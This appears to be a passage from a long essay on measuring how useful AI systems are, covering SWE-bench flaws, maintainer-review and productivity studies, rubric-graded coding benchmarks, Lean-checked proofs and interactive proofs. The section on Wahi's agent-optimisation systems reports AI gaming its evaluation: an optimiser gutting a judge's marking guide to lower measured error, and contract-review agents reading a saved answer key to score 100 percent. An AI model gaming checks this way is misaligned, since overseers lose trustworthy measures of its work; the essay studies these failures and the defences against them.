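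SWE-bench seemed to measure usefulness without new human labels. Real users had asked for the fixes, maintainers had accepted a version of each one, and developers could easily rerun the tests on every new model. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems, with three experts reviewing each, and kept 500 that seemed fair. Scores on this smaller set, called SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

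### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems.

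The most common fault, in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was tests that required one particular implementation. In one case the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a candidate could fix the issue correctly and still fail by giving the function another name. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests covered behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. One pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and its tests checked all three, but candidates saw a description of only one.

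Candidates could still pass such tests by reproducing the original fix from their training data, since the projects are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting that the issue didn't require but that the project had added in a later release.

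The research group Epoch AI deletes the later history of each repository before testing so that a candidate can't look up the human solution, though it could still have learned that solution in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the problems contain errors, and now marks the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI's audit implies a higher figure. It found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of those and solved the rest would score 84 percent. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 97 percent on 1 September 2026, which leaves at most 15 failures in 500 problems, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have remembered fixes or guessed what the tests required, or some of the tests may be less unfair than the auditors thought. The score doesn't show which of these explanations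 is right. Vals AI, a testing company, no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

### What maintainers would merge

Even a fair test checks only what a program does, and maintainers also care about how its code is written. To measure the difference, the nonprofit METR (2026) had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written changes as if they were real pull requests. The changes came from five models and covered 95 issues. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

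METR's counts imply that the models passed the tests on about 56 percent of the issues on average, but that the maintainers would have merged changes for about 21 percent. The maintainers would have merged fewer than two in five of the changes that passed.

Maintainers don't always agree with earlier merge decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they approved 68 percent. METR divided the AI systems' merge rate by this figure, which raised it to a little over 30 percent, still 24 percentage points below the rate at which their code passed the tests.

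The correction assumes that maintainers mistakenly reject about a third of good changes but never approve a bad one. If they approved 5 percent of the bad ones, the models' true rate would be about 25 percent, by the formula given earlier for a judge's score. But maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which would make 68 percent too high and the correction too small.

The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the change didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. More thorough tests could catch many failures of the first two kinds. They can't catch long-winded code, which runs just as well but is harder to change later. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code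 quality, so a test score would show little of the improvement.

All five models date from 2025 or earlier. They had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after comments, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Maintainers normally expect contributors to add new tests, but in this study they had to ignore the absence of them. The study is stronger evidence that code can pass tests without being mergeable than of how often this happens with current models.

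METR found little sign that the tests reject good changes. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and judged a change valid for only one issue. OpenAI's audit, which seems to conflict with this finding, covered only problems a model often failed and asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected one. METR's sample was also small enough that the true rate could be close to one in five.

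If changes that fail the tests are nearly always bad, running the tests first saves maintainers a lot of work, though they still have to read the changes that pass. At METR's average rates, and with unlimited test results, reviewing 100 changes that passed would give about as precise an estimate of the merge rate as reviewing 225 changes picked at random.

### Writing down the maintainer's standards

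Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to build maintainers' judgment into the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks as blockers those that a change must meet to be merged. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many criteria it meets, weighted by importance.

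Programs and AI models grade the candidates' changes without a maintainer reading them. Ordinary tests check what the code does, and other programs check that the change follows the project's formatting rules and leaves unrelated files alone. The grader also runs the candidate's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on faulty code hasn't detected the fault. When a valid solution uses unexpected names, an AI model adapts the tests to fit, which addresses the `get_annotation` problem. An AI judge then assesses style and design against the maintainer's written criteria.

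One task was to add a function and use it to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines separately. The output matched that of a correct solution, so the code would have passed a test of its output. But if someone later changed where warnings go, only the first line would move, and the maintainer had made this flaw a reason to reject the code.

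Each author checked the criteria by trying to score well with a lazy or wrong solution, and by writing an unusual but valid one to see whether it passed. The author also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separated them. Other developers and a Cognition researcher then reviewed the task. Lu and colleagues report an error rate 81 percent below that of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI now recommends, but they apply this figure to wrongly accepted solutions in one place and to all grading errors in another.

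They don't report how often the finished grader agrees with maintainers who read the same AI-written changes afresh, as METR did for ordinary tests. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had merged, so a second maintainer might well choose different blockers. Since a candidate that misses one blocker scores zero, some of the results could depend on who wrote the task.

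Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, keeps this method but uses larger tasks, more projects and 43 percent more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if an issue describes a fault in one part of the code and a related part has the same fault, the candidate should fix both. OpenAI's auditors had objected to tests for things the issue didn't mention, but here maintainers decided which unmentioned things a competent contributor would work out, and no program could have made that decision for them.

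Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 and Grok 4.7 with 28.6. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1 percent for Fable 5.2. These scores aren't the shares of changes that maintainers would merge, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style. The share of changes that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score, and probably higher.

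Cognition also sells coding models and ranks them on its own benchmark. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) announced that SWE-2 scored 50.0 percent on the earlier version, FrontierCode 1.1, close to the best models then available. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9 percent and fell behind three models it had beaten before. The gain from Cognition's training still seems to have carried over to the new version, which suggests that Cognition had not trained SWE-2 too closely on the old one. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which fell from 44.2 to 17.7 percent, and SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 was 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one.

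Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn them in training. A candidate also scores zero if it looks up a solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Keeping the tasks private makes the grading harder for outsiders to check, and Epoch AI takes the scores from Cognition's own data.

Maintainers' past decisions were also imperfect. In 80 percent of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the model solution differs from the change that the project had merged, and reviewers often found subtle faults in the merged version. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in code that a project had already accepted. Cognition's staff confirmed it and told the maintainers.

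### Do developers know whether AI helps them?

A maintainer's approval also doesn't show whether AI saves programmers time. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

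Those results are for the tools of early 2025, and METR (2026) has since run a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

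METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although lower pay may also have deterred them. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to account for the missing developers and tasks, and estimates a speed-up of about 20 percent under assumptions chosen to favour AI.

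People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. An 18 percent saving in time means working about 1.2 times as fast. The survey covered different people using newer tools, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, and some of the difference may be real.

METR also asked respondents how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Value can rise less than speed because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need one. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could examine the published work of two of them, and concluded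 that both had overstated their gains.

A human label is therefore not always good evidence of usefulness, even when it comes from an expert describing her own work. An AI judge trained on the developers' reports from the 2025 trial could have predicted them perfectly and still concluded that AI sped the developers up, when it had slowed them down. To learn the effect on time, researchers had to randomise tasks and measure how long they took.

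An AI judge can't easily estimate how long work would have taken without AI when there is no record to compare against. Epoch AI had no such record when it wanted to estimate the engineering effort behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it asked AI judges, and it describes their answers as noisy. It also treats the implied time saving as an upper limit, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

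The developers' refusal to work without AI is good evidence that they approve of it, but weak evidence about their productivity. They may have overestimated how much faster it made them, but they may also have found the work easier or more pleasant. Those benefits are part of usefulness too, and task times don't measure them.

### Letting tests overrule an AI judge

Since tests and AI judges miss different things, developers can use both, but they have to decide which to follow when the two disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that automatically improve AI agents, mainly agents that review contracts. In these systems, one model rewrites an agent's instructions, the agent repeats its task, and the system keeps the new instructions if the score goes up.

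An early prototype used a model to improve an AI judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The model replaced the judge's entire marking guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the scoring program couldn't read, so the program filled in a 3 for every rating. Because the reference ratings were mostly near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The system chose the broken version as the best, and a person found the mistake.

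In another case, agents reviewing contracts found the answer key among saved files and scored 100 percent on 47 cases. Without access to files, they scored 68.1 percent. Wahi noticed because one answer in the key wrongly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reviewer would do. He now plants impossible cases like this so that a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

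In his later design, a program first checks every proposed change to an agent's instructions. It limits the number of edits, looks for added instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the output format hasn't changed. An AI judge then reads the proposal and assesses what the program can't, such as whether a new rule is general or applies only to one example. The system applies a change only if both approve, and reverses it if the agent's pass rate then falls.

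Wahi counts 13 changes that the fixed checks rejected or reversed in about 50 rounds, 6 of them because the pass rate had dropped. One of the 13 is the placeholder incident, which he says a person caught, so the count slightly overstates what the checks caught.

It makes sense to combine tests with judgment when evaluating code. One program never released the memory it used, yet an AI judge praised its tidy style and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. A test that ran the program under heavy load would have exposed the fault, but it would not have caught the long-winded code that METR's maintainers rejected.

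Fixed checks still depend on correct labels. In one case, a data-loading error marked some faulty contracts as acceptable, so the system counted an agent's correct reports of missing tax clauses as mistakes. The system then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, and the score improved. A rule that reverses changes when the pass rate falls would not have reversed this change, because the pass rate rose. For agents that write free-form text, an AI judge also decides which cases pass, so the fixed rule only compares one set of AI verdicts with another.

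The evidence comes from ten sets of between 9 and 100 cases, and every agent and judge belonged to one model family, so the judges may have shared many of the agents' errors. Wahi acknowledges that senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match them scored the other 39. His most effective change to the judge was making it explain its reasoning before giving a score, which raised the number of exact matches with the reference scores from 23 to 28. Because most of those reference scores came from the tuned model, the change may have brought the judge closer to that model but not to the engineers.

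## Mathematical proofs that a machine can check

A mathematical proof covers every case, whereas a software test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. If the proof is written in enough detail, a computer can check every step. Mathematics is therefore the best counterexample to the argument that an AI system can only forecast what people would say. People state once what they want proved. A candidate far more able than they are then looks for a proof, and a simple program can check it without anyone having to read it or supply another human label.

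The argument depended on the premise that past human verdicts may not cover what a new candidate produces. A proof checker applies the same rules to a textbook proof and to one that no mathematician would have thought of, so it doesn't use past verdicts. People still have to decide whether they want the theorem.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633. The simplest method is to divide 8,633 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, until one leaves no remainder. This takes 24 divisions and ends at 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication.

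The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. The method needs at most 25 divisions for a 4-digit number, 1,229 for an 8-digit number, and about 5.8 million for a 16-digit number. The check is still one multiplication, which a patient person can do on paper. Cleverer methods find factors faster, and the person checking doesn't need to know them.

Someone who can multiply but not factor can measure how well an AI system factors. She multiplies smaller numbers to make 100 large ones, gives the large ones to the system, and checks the factors it returns by multiplying them. This is a certificate in the strict sense because it needs no human labels, but it doesn't show that anybody had a use for the factors.

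### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that he uses Lean mainly because its library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of checked mathematics. He also reports that AI systems now make it practical for mathematicians to check their own papers in Lean.

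A short example on the home page of Lean defines a prime as a whole number above 1 with no divisor between 1 and itself. It then proves, in two cases, that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. If the number is prime, it is its own prime factor. Otherwise some smaller number above 1 divides it, and by the same argument that smaller number has a prime factor, which also divides the original number. The author leaves out some routine steps, and a command called `grind` searches for them.

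People, search commands and AI systems can all contribute to a proof, and none of them has to be reliable. As Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, every finished proof has to pass through the kernel, a small program that checks it. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the kernel, the software and hardware that run it, and a few axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. They also have to trust that the formal statement means what its author intended.

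Kernel faults became a practical worry in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding them. Developers had found very few serious ones in earlier years. Some people feared that an AI agent would exploit a fault to pass off a false proof instead of finding a real one. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked.

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. Lean now comes with four besides the official one (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it is consistent, so an ordinary programming mistake can't lead it to accept a false theorem. Claude wrote con-leche and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The official checker verified the proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory contains no contradiction. A fault in con-leche's compiler could still introduce errors, so there is also a version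 in a different programming language.

An AI system therefore wrote part of the software that now checks AI systems' proofs. This is less circular than using Claude as an AI judge, because Con-leche follows fixed rules that other people and programs can inspect, and it applies them the same way when the candidate is a Claude model. Checkers can share faults, as AI judges share errors, but a false proof would have to pass all of them, including those that other people wrote in other languages.

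### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used.

About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. The three withdrawn manuscripts did not. This fits the view that Lean catches errors, but the evidence is weak because all three were withdrawn because of the same mistake, and a manuscript chosen at random would have had about a 55 percent chance of lacking Lean code.

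TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. About 9 percent of them therefore led to a published result. That percentage is hard to interpret as a measure of capability, because some manuscripts report progress instead of a full solution and because it depends on how hard the chosen problems were.

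Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition offers three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the solver must find a setting of the variables that meets every condition. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but $n$ variables have $2^n$ possible settings. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI's method takes

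$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, where $m$ is the number of conditions. The exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of $n$, so no such $c$ exists.

In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. He had not verified the proof himself but considered it safe to assume the hypothesis was false. Other researchers had already posted simpler proofs, so his confidence didn't rest on Lean alone.

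The refutation leaves the P versus NP question open. P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" that quickly. Every question in P is also in NP. If the two classes were equal, every question with proofs that can be checked that quickly could also be answered that quickly, and verification shortcuts would be much less useful. Most computer scientists expect the classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

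On 20 November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Maier (2026) in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge released only a four-page note and Lean code, with no conventional paper. The code ran to 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without sleeping.

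Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The independent checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several more checkers had accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

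The candidate had solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years, and programs with no mathematical insight confirmed the solution. No theorem about weak judges rules out such a check. Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to judges that err at least as often as the candidate, but a sound proof checker makes no errors of the relevant kind.

### Whether the statement means what people meant

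A checker can establish that a stated theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the statement expresses what its author had in mind. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean which asserts that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

That mistake is harmless, since no proof of a false statement will pass. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the author had also required $c$ to be smaller than $a$, the statement would be trivially true, because $c^n$ would already be smaller than $a^n$. Every checker would accept a correct proof of that statement, but the proof would not establish Fermat's theorem.

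The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Other problems are harder to state formally. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks.

In another case, the company Axiom used an AI system to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. He says the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

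This is reasonable evidence, because a wrongly defined group would probably make the classification false and so unprovable. But it can't reveal a definition in the list that accidentally covers extra groups, because the theorem would still be true, though it would rule out less than mathematicians think.

Readers also have to check whether the code covers the paper's main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 came with code that did not state the main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only an intermediate result. According to Xena, OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. An evaluator who counted every paper with working Lean code as a verified success would have overstated what Lean had verified.

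### Whether anyone needs the theorem

A correctly stated theorem may still be of little use. Suppose the constant hidden in the 3-SAT formula is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. With 1,000 variables, the exponent is about 1,050, so the method would be no faster than trying every setting. The exponent drops to half the number of variables only when there are about $10^{77}$ variables. The real constant may be different, but the formula alone is no reason to expect a faster program for scheduling deliveries. Fortnow also points out that the result yields nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places.

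Theorists still value the result highly because many other results assumed the hypothesis. Their interest makes the proof useful, and it existed before the AI system began work. Mathematicians had likewise been interested in Riemann's question for generations. In both cases, people did their part of the evaluation in advance by choosing the problem and agreeing on its wording. People can use one such judgment for any number of candidates and attempts, whereas GDPval's experts had to grade every new model.

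However, mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, which a list of open problems doesn't capture. The publication page of Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a separate refutation by a Claude model, labels the text as primarily AI-generated and lists the extent of human understanding as "some parts". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians who advised OpenAI on its October release called it "the beginning, not the completion".

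In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry about calls to translate all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible. They welcome a well-coordinated effort but expect a bad one to waste resources and probably do lasting damage. A checker would accept the library from either effort, since every proof in both could be valid. A planned leaderboard from Lean likewise deliberately accepts any correct solution, without trying to measure whether the code is readable or reusable.

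Mathematicians also have rules about conduct, and a proof checker cannot determine whether someone has followed them. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), published before the October release, the mathematician Fournier-Facio says OpenAI should meet the same academic standards as its human colleagues. The company replied that it was doing so.

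The method also works for some practical software. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes tools that translate cryptographic code into Lean, where AI systems prove that it meets a mathematical specification. The kernel checks each proof, so a mistake by the AI system can't make a false claim pass. People still have to get the specification right and trust the translation. Cryptography suits this approach because engineers can often write down exactly what the code must compute, whereas the bakery owner couldn't write down exactly what makes a contract good.

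### Questioning a stronger prover

Besides written proofs, another verification shortcut is the interactive proof, in which a checker with little computing power, called the verifier, questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The questions are random, so the prover can't prepare for them.

Suppose a program asserts that two networks, each with 30 points and some lines between them, are different. This means that no relabelling of the points turns one network into the other. The verifier can't try all the relabellings, because there are about $2.7\times10^{32}$. It can do this instead:

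1. Toss a coin in secret to choose one of the two networks.
2. Relabel the points of that network at random and send the copy to the program.
3. Ask which of the two networks the copy came from.
4. Reject the assertion if the answer is wrong. Otherwise start again with a new toss.

If the networks are different, a sufficiently able program can always tell which one was copied. If they are the same, the copy could equally well have come from either, so even the cleverest program can only guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is $1/2^{20}$, about one in a million. So the verifier can bound its own error without knowing how the program works or how often it has been right before.

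The verifier can also use the program to check the program's own answers, which is known as program checking. A model always passes the self-grading evaluator that Murty and colleagues describe, because it agrees with itself. Agreeing with itself doesn't help the program here, because the result of the coin toss is hidden from it.

As *State of the Art Report* (2023) explains, Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in the class PSPACE has such a protocol. PSPACE contains all yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. One example is determining which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. But the theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that any real AI system could play that role.

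### Models that prove each answer

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) apply interactive proofs to AI systems. A person who knows that a model scores 90 percent on algebra can't tell from that score whether its answer to one particular question is right. Amit and colleagues therefore train a model to give an answer and then prove to a verifier that the answer is correct.

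Their verifier is an ordinary algorithm that people have written for a particular task. Let $F^*(x)$ be the right answer to question $x$. The verifier must satisfy two conditions. Completeness means that some honest prover can always convince it of a right answer. Soundness means that for every prover $P$, every question $x$ and every wrong answer $y$,

$$\Pr[V\text{ accepts }y\text{ after questioning }P]\le s$$

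where $s$ is a small allowed probability of error. Soundness covers every question and every model, including future ones that know exactly how the verifier works. No past agreement rate gives an AI judge such a guarantee.

The guarantee for the model itself is weaker and holds only on average. The model's verifiability, $\beta$, is the share of questions for which it gives an answer and convinces the verifier that the answer is correct. The share it answers correctly must be at least $\beta-s$. If the verifier accepts 96 percent of the answers and $s$ is 1 percent, the model is right at least 95 percent of the time. An evaluator can estimate $\beta$ on thousands of new questions without human labels, subject to ordinary sampling error. The resulting bound may understate how often the model is right, because the model gets no credit for correct answers that it can't prove.

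Amit and colleagues tried this on the greatest common divisor, the task that Huyen used as an example of easy checking. Suppose the model answers 5 for 15 and 20. It can support the answer by also giving the numbers −1 and 1. The verifier confirms that 5 divides both 15 and 20 and that −1 × 15 + 1 × 20 = 5. Any number that divides both 15 and 20 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 5, and the same reasoning shows that a wrong answer can never pass the check.

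According to Papernotes' summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the best training method reached 96 percent verifiability. Any computer can do the task easily, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a model can learn to prove its answers than that this saves work in practice. A related method, which rewards a model whenever a verifier accepts its answer, has since become a common way to train language models.

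The guarantee requires a verifier of this kind. In *Pseudointelligence*, the evaluator instead learns its task from examples, and nobody can prove in general that a learned evaluator rejects every wrong answer. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a language model acting as evaluator may reject valid arguments or miss flawed ones when it works near the limit of its ability. People make such mistakes too, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) criticises most earlier work for assuming that the checker makes no mistakes.

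### Two provers and one human label

Competition between provers can reduce how much the verifier has to find out for itself. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers a verifier that must choose the better of two models with help from two competing provers, at least one of which is honest. In the paper's example, the models predict how proteins interact, and finding the true answer requires an expensive experiment.

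In the simplest version, the researcher picks a random sample of proteins and asks both provers for the true results. If the provers agree, she uses their answers. If they disagree, she runs the experiment for one disputed result herself. An honest prover is never wrong, so this one experiment shows which prover is dishonest, and she can use the honest one's answers for the whole sample. A more elaborate version works even when both models are very accurate and differ on few proteins. It can ensure, with high probability, that the chosen model's error rate is at most, say, 10 percent higher than the better model's.

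This protocol might let an evaluator choose between two AI systems on usefulness with a single human label, but only if the provers know the true answers. If the truth is what commercial lawyers think of a contract, an honest prover has to ask lawyers or predict their opinions perfectly. The protocol therefore moves most of the human labelling from the evaluator to the provers. If both provers predict lawyers' opinions with similar AI models, they may make the same mistakes, leaving the evaluator with no disagreement to investigate.

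Disagreements among GDPval's experts show that human verdicts are also less reliable than the protocol requires. A single lawyer with an unusual opinion could make the honest prover look dishonest, and the evaluator would then use the wrong prover's answers for everything else. Asking several lawyers about the disputed contract would still be cheap, but it helps only if lawyers generally agree.

### How many tasks are easy to check?

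Mathematics may be unusual in having answers that are easier to check than to produce, or it may be one example of a common pattern. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, argues that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. Checking a sudoku, for example, takes far less time than solving it. Wei also describes tasks that are about as hard to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and others that are harder to check. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

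People can make a task easier to check by preparing something to check against, such as an answer key or a set of tests. Wei thinks AI systems will learn to solve every solvable task that is easy to check, because developers can train them on such tasks. The tasks that suit training best have five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. The autumn's proofs support his prediction for mathematics.

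One of his examples, that a layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works, is less convincing. She can see that the photographs load, but she can't see whether the site leaks passwords or whether engineers will be able to maintain it. Software tests often miss faults like these too.

John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, thinks such hidden faults are normal. He is responding to Paul Christiano, a fellow AI safety researcher, who has argued that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Wentworth expects that most things in his house, such as his keyboard, chair and refrigerator, are worse than they need to be in ways he hasn't noticed. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix the faults. He expects the same when people delegate difficult work to AI systems, because people often don't understand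 what they want.

A comment under the essay extends the refrigerator example to an AI system that presents a mathematical proof that one refrigerator is the best for a particular buyer, given her long-term values. She could run a proof checker on it, but she couldn't tell whether its assumptions about her values were right. The mistaken version of Fermat's theorem poses the same problem, but it can be compared with the vetted statement in Mathlib, which has no equivalent for her values.

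One reply is that the buyer doesn't need the best refrigerator, only one that is worth its price, which is much easier to judge. Popular products may also contain good ideas that the buyer never notices, so what the buyer misses isn't always a fault. Another reply comes from code review, where a good reviewer who can't follow a piece of code asks for something simpler, so only the faults that look fine get through. A further reply is that nobody can state the refrigerator problem precisely, so it isn't a problem in the sense of complexity theory, and a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't help.

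The last reply is correct, but it helps Wentworth's case on usefulness, since most of what people want from AI systems is hard to state precisely. The reply about code review is stronger. An evaluator can also ask a second AI system to look for faults. If it points out that a clause lets the mill raise prices without notice, the bakery owner can check this by reading the clause. This makes it much easier to reject bad work. It doesn't show that work is good, because the second system may have missed a fault, or found one that the owner can't understand.

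Wei and Wentworth disagree more about how common each kind of task is than about particular tasks. GDPval's tasks come from ordinary professional work and lack Wei's first two properties, since experts often disagree about which result is better and take a long time to decide. On that evidence, Wentworth is more accurate about professional work and Wei is more accurate about mathematics.

### Properties that people settle and properties the world settles

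Checks for other kinds of work may improve as AI judges improve. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a list of properties that AI systems have checked, such as accurate facts and consistent logic. A legal memo might come with its citations already checked. His model is proof-writing in Lean, where an AI system produces many proofs and a checker picks out the sound ones.

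Cunningham distinguishes internal properties from external ones. Human judgment determines internal properties, such as whether a joke is funny, while facts about the world determine external ones, such as whether a medical treatment works. He thinks checking internal properties takes few resources and checking external ones takes many. In the bakery's contract, the owner's approval is internal and the recovery of her losses is external. Acceptance lies in between, because a lawyer who signs is making a human judgment but also predicting what an arbitrator will decide.

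His list of things that are easy to check includes both jokes and formal proofs, but the difference between them matters for AI judges. A person can easily tell whether she finds a joke funny, while an AI judge can only predict her reaction. A program can check a proof with no person involved. Proofs and sudokus are better treated as a separate category, because fixed rules determine whether they are correct.

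For internal properties, an AI judge needs human labels, but these are cheap and plentiful, and the judge can become very accurate where people agree. The main danger is that people start to adopt the judge's opinions, as Prewitt fears. For external properties, more human opinions may not help at all. An AI judge that perfectly predicted which chatbot answers doctors approve of would still have no information about what the participants in the Oxford trial did with those answers.

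Cunningham suggests, without giving measurements, that AI systems may be better at reviewing papers than at writing them. If so, Dorner and colleagues' factor-of-two limit would not apply to them. His suggestion is more plausible for finding internal faults, such as a contradiction between two clauses, than for finding external ones.

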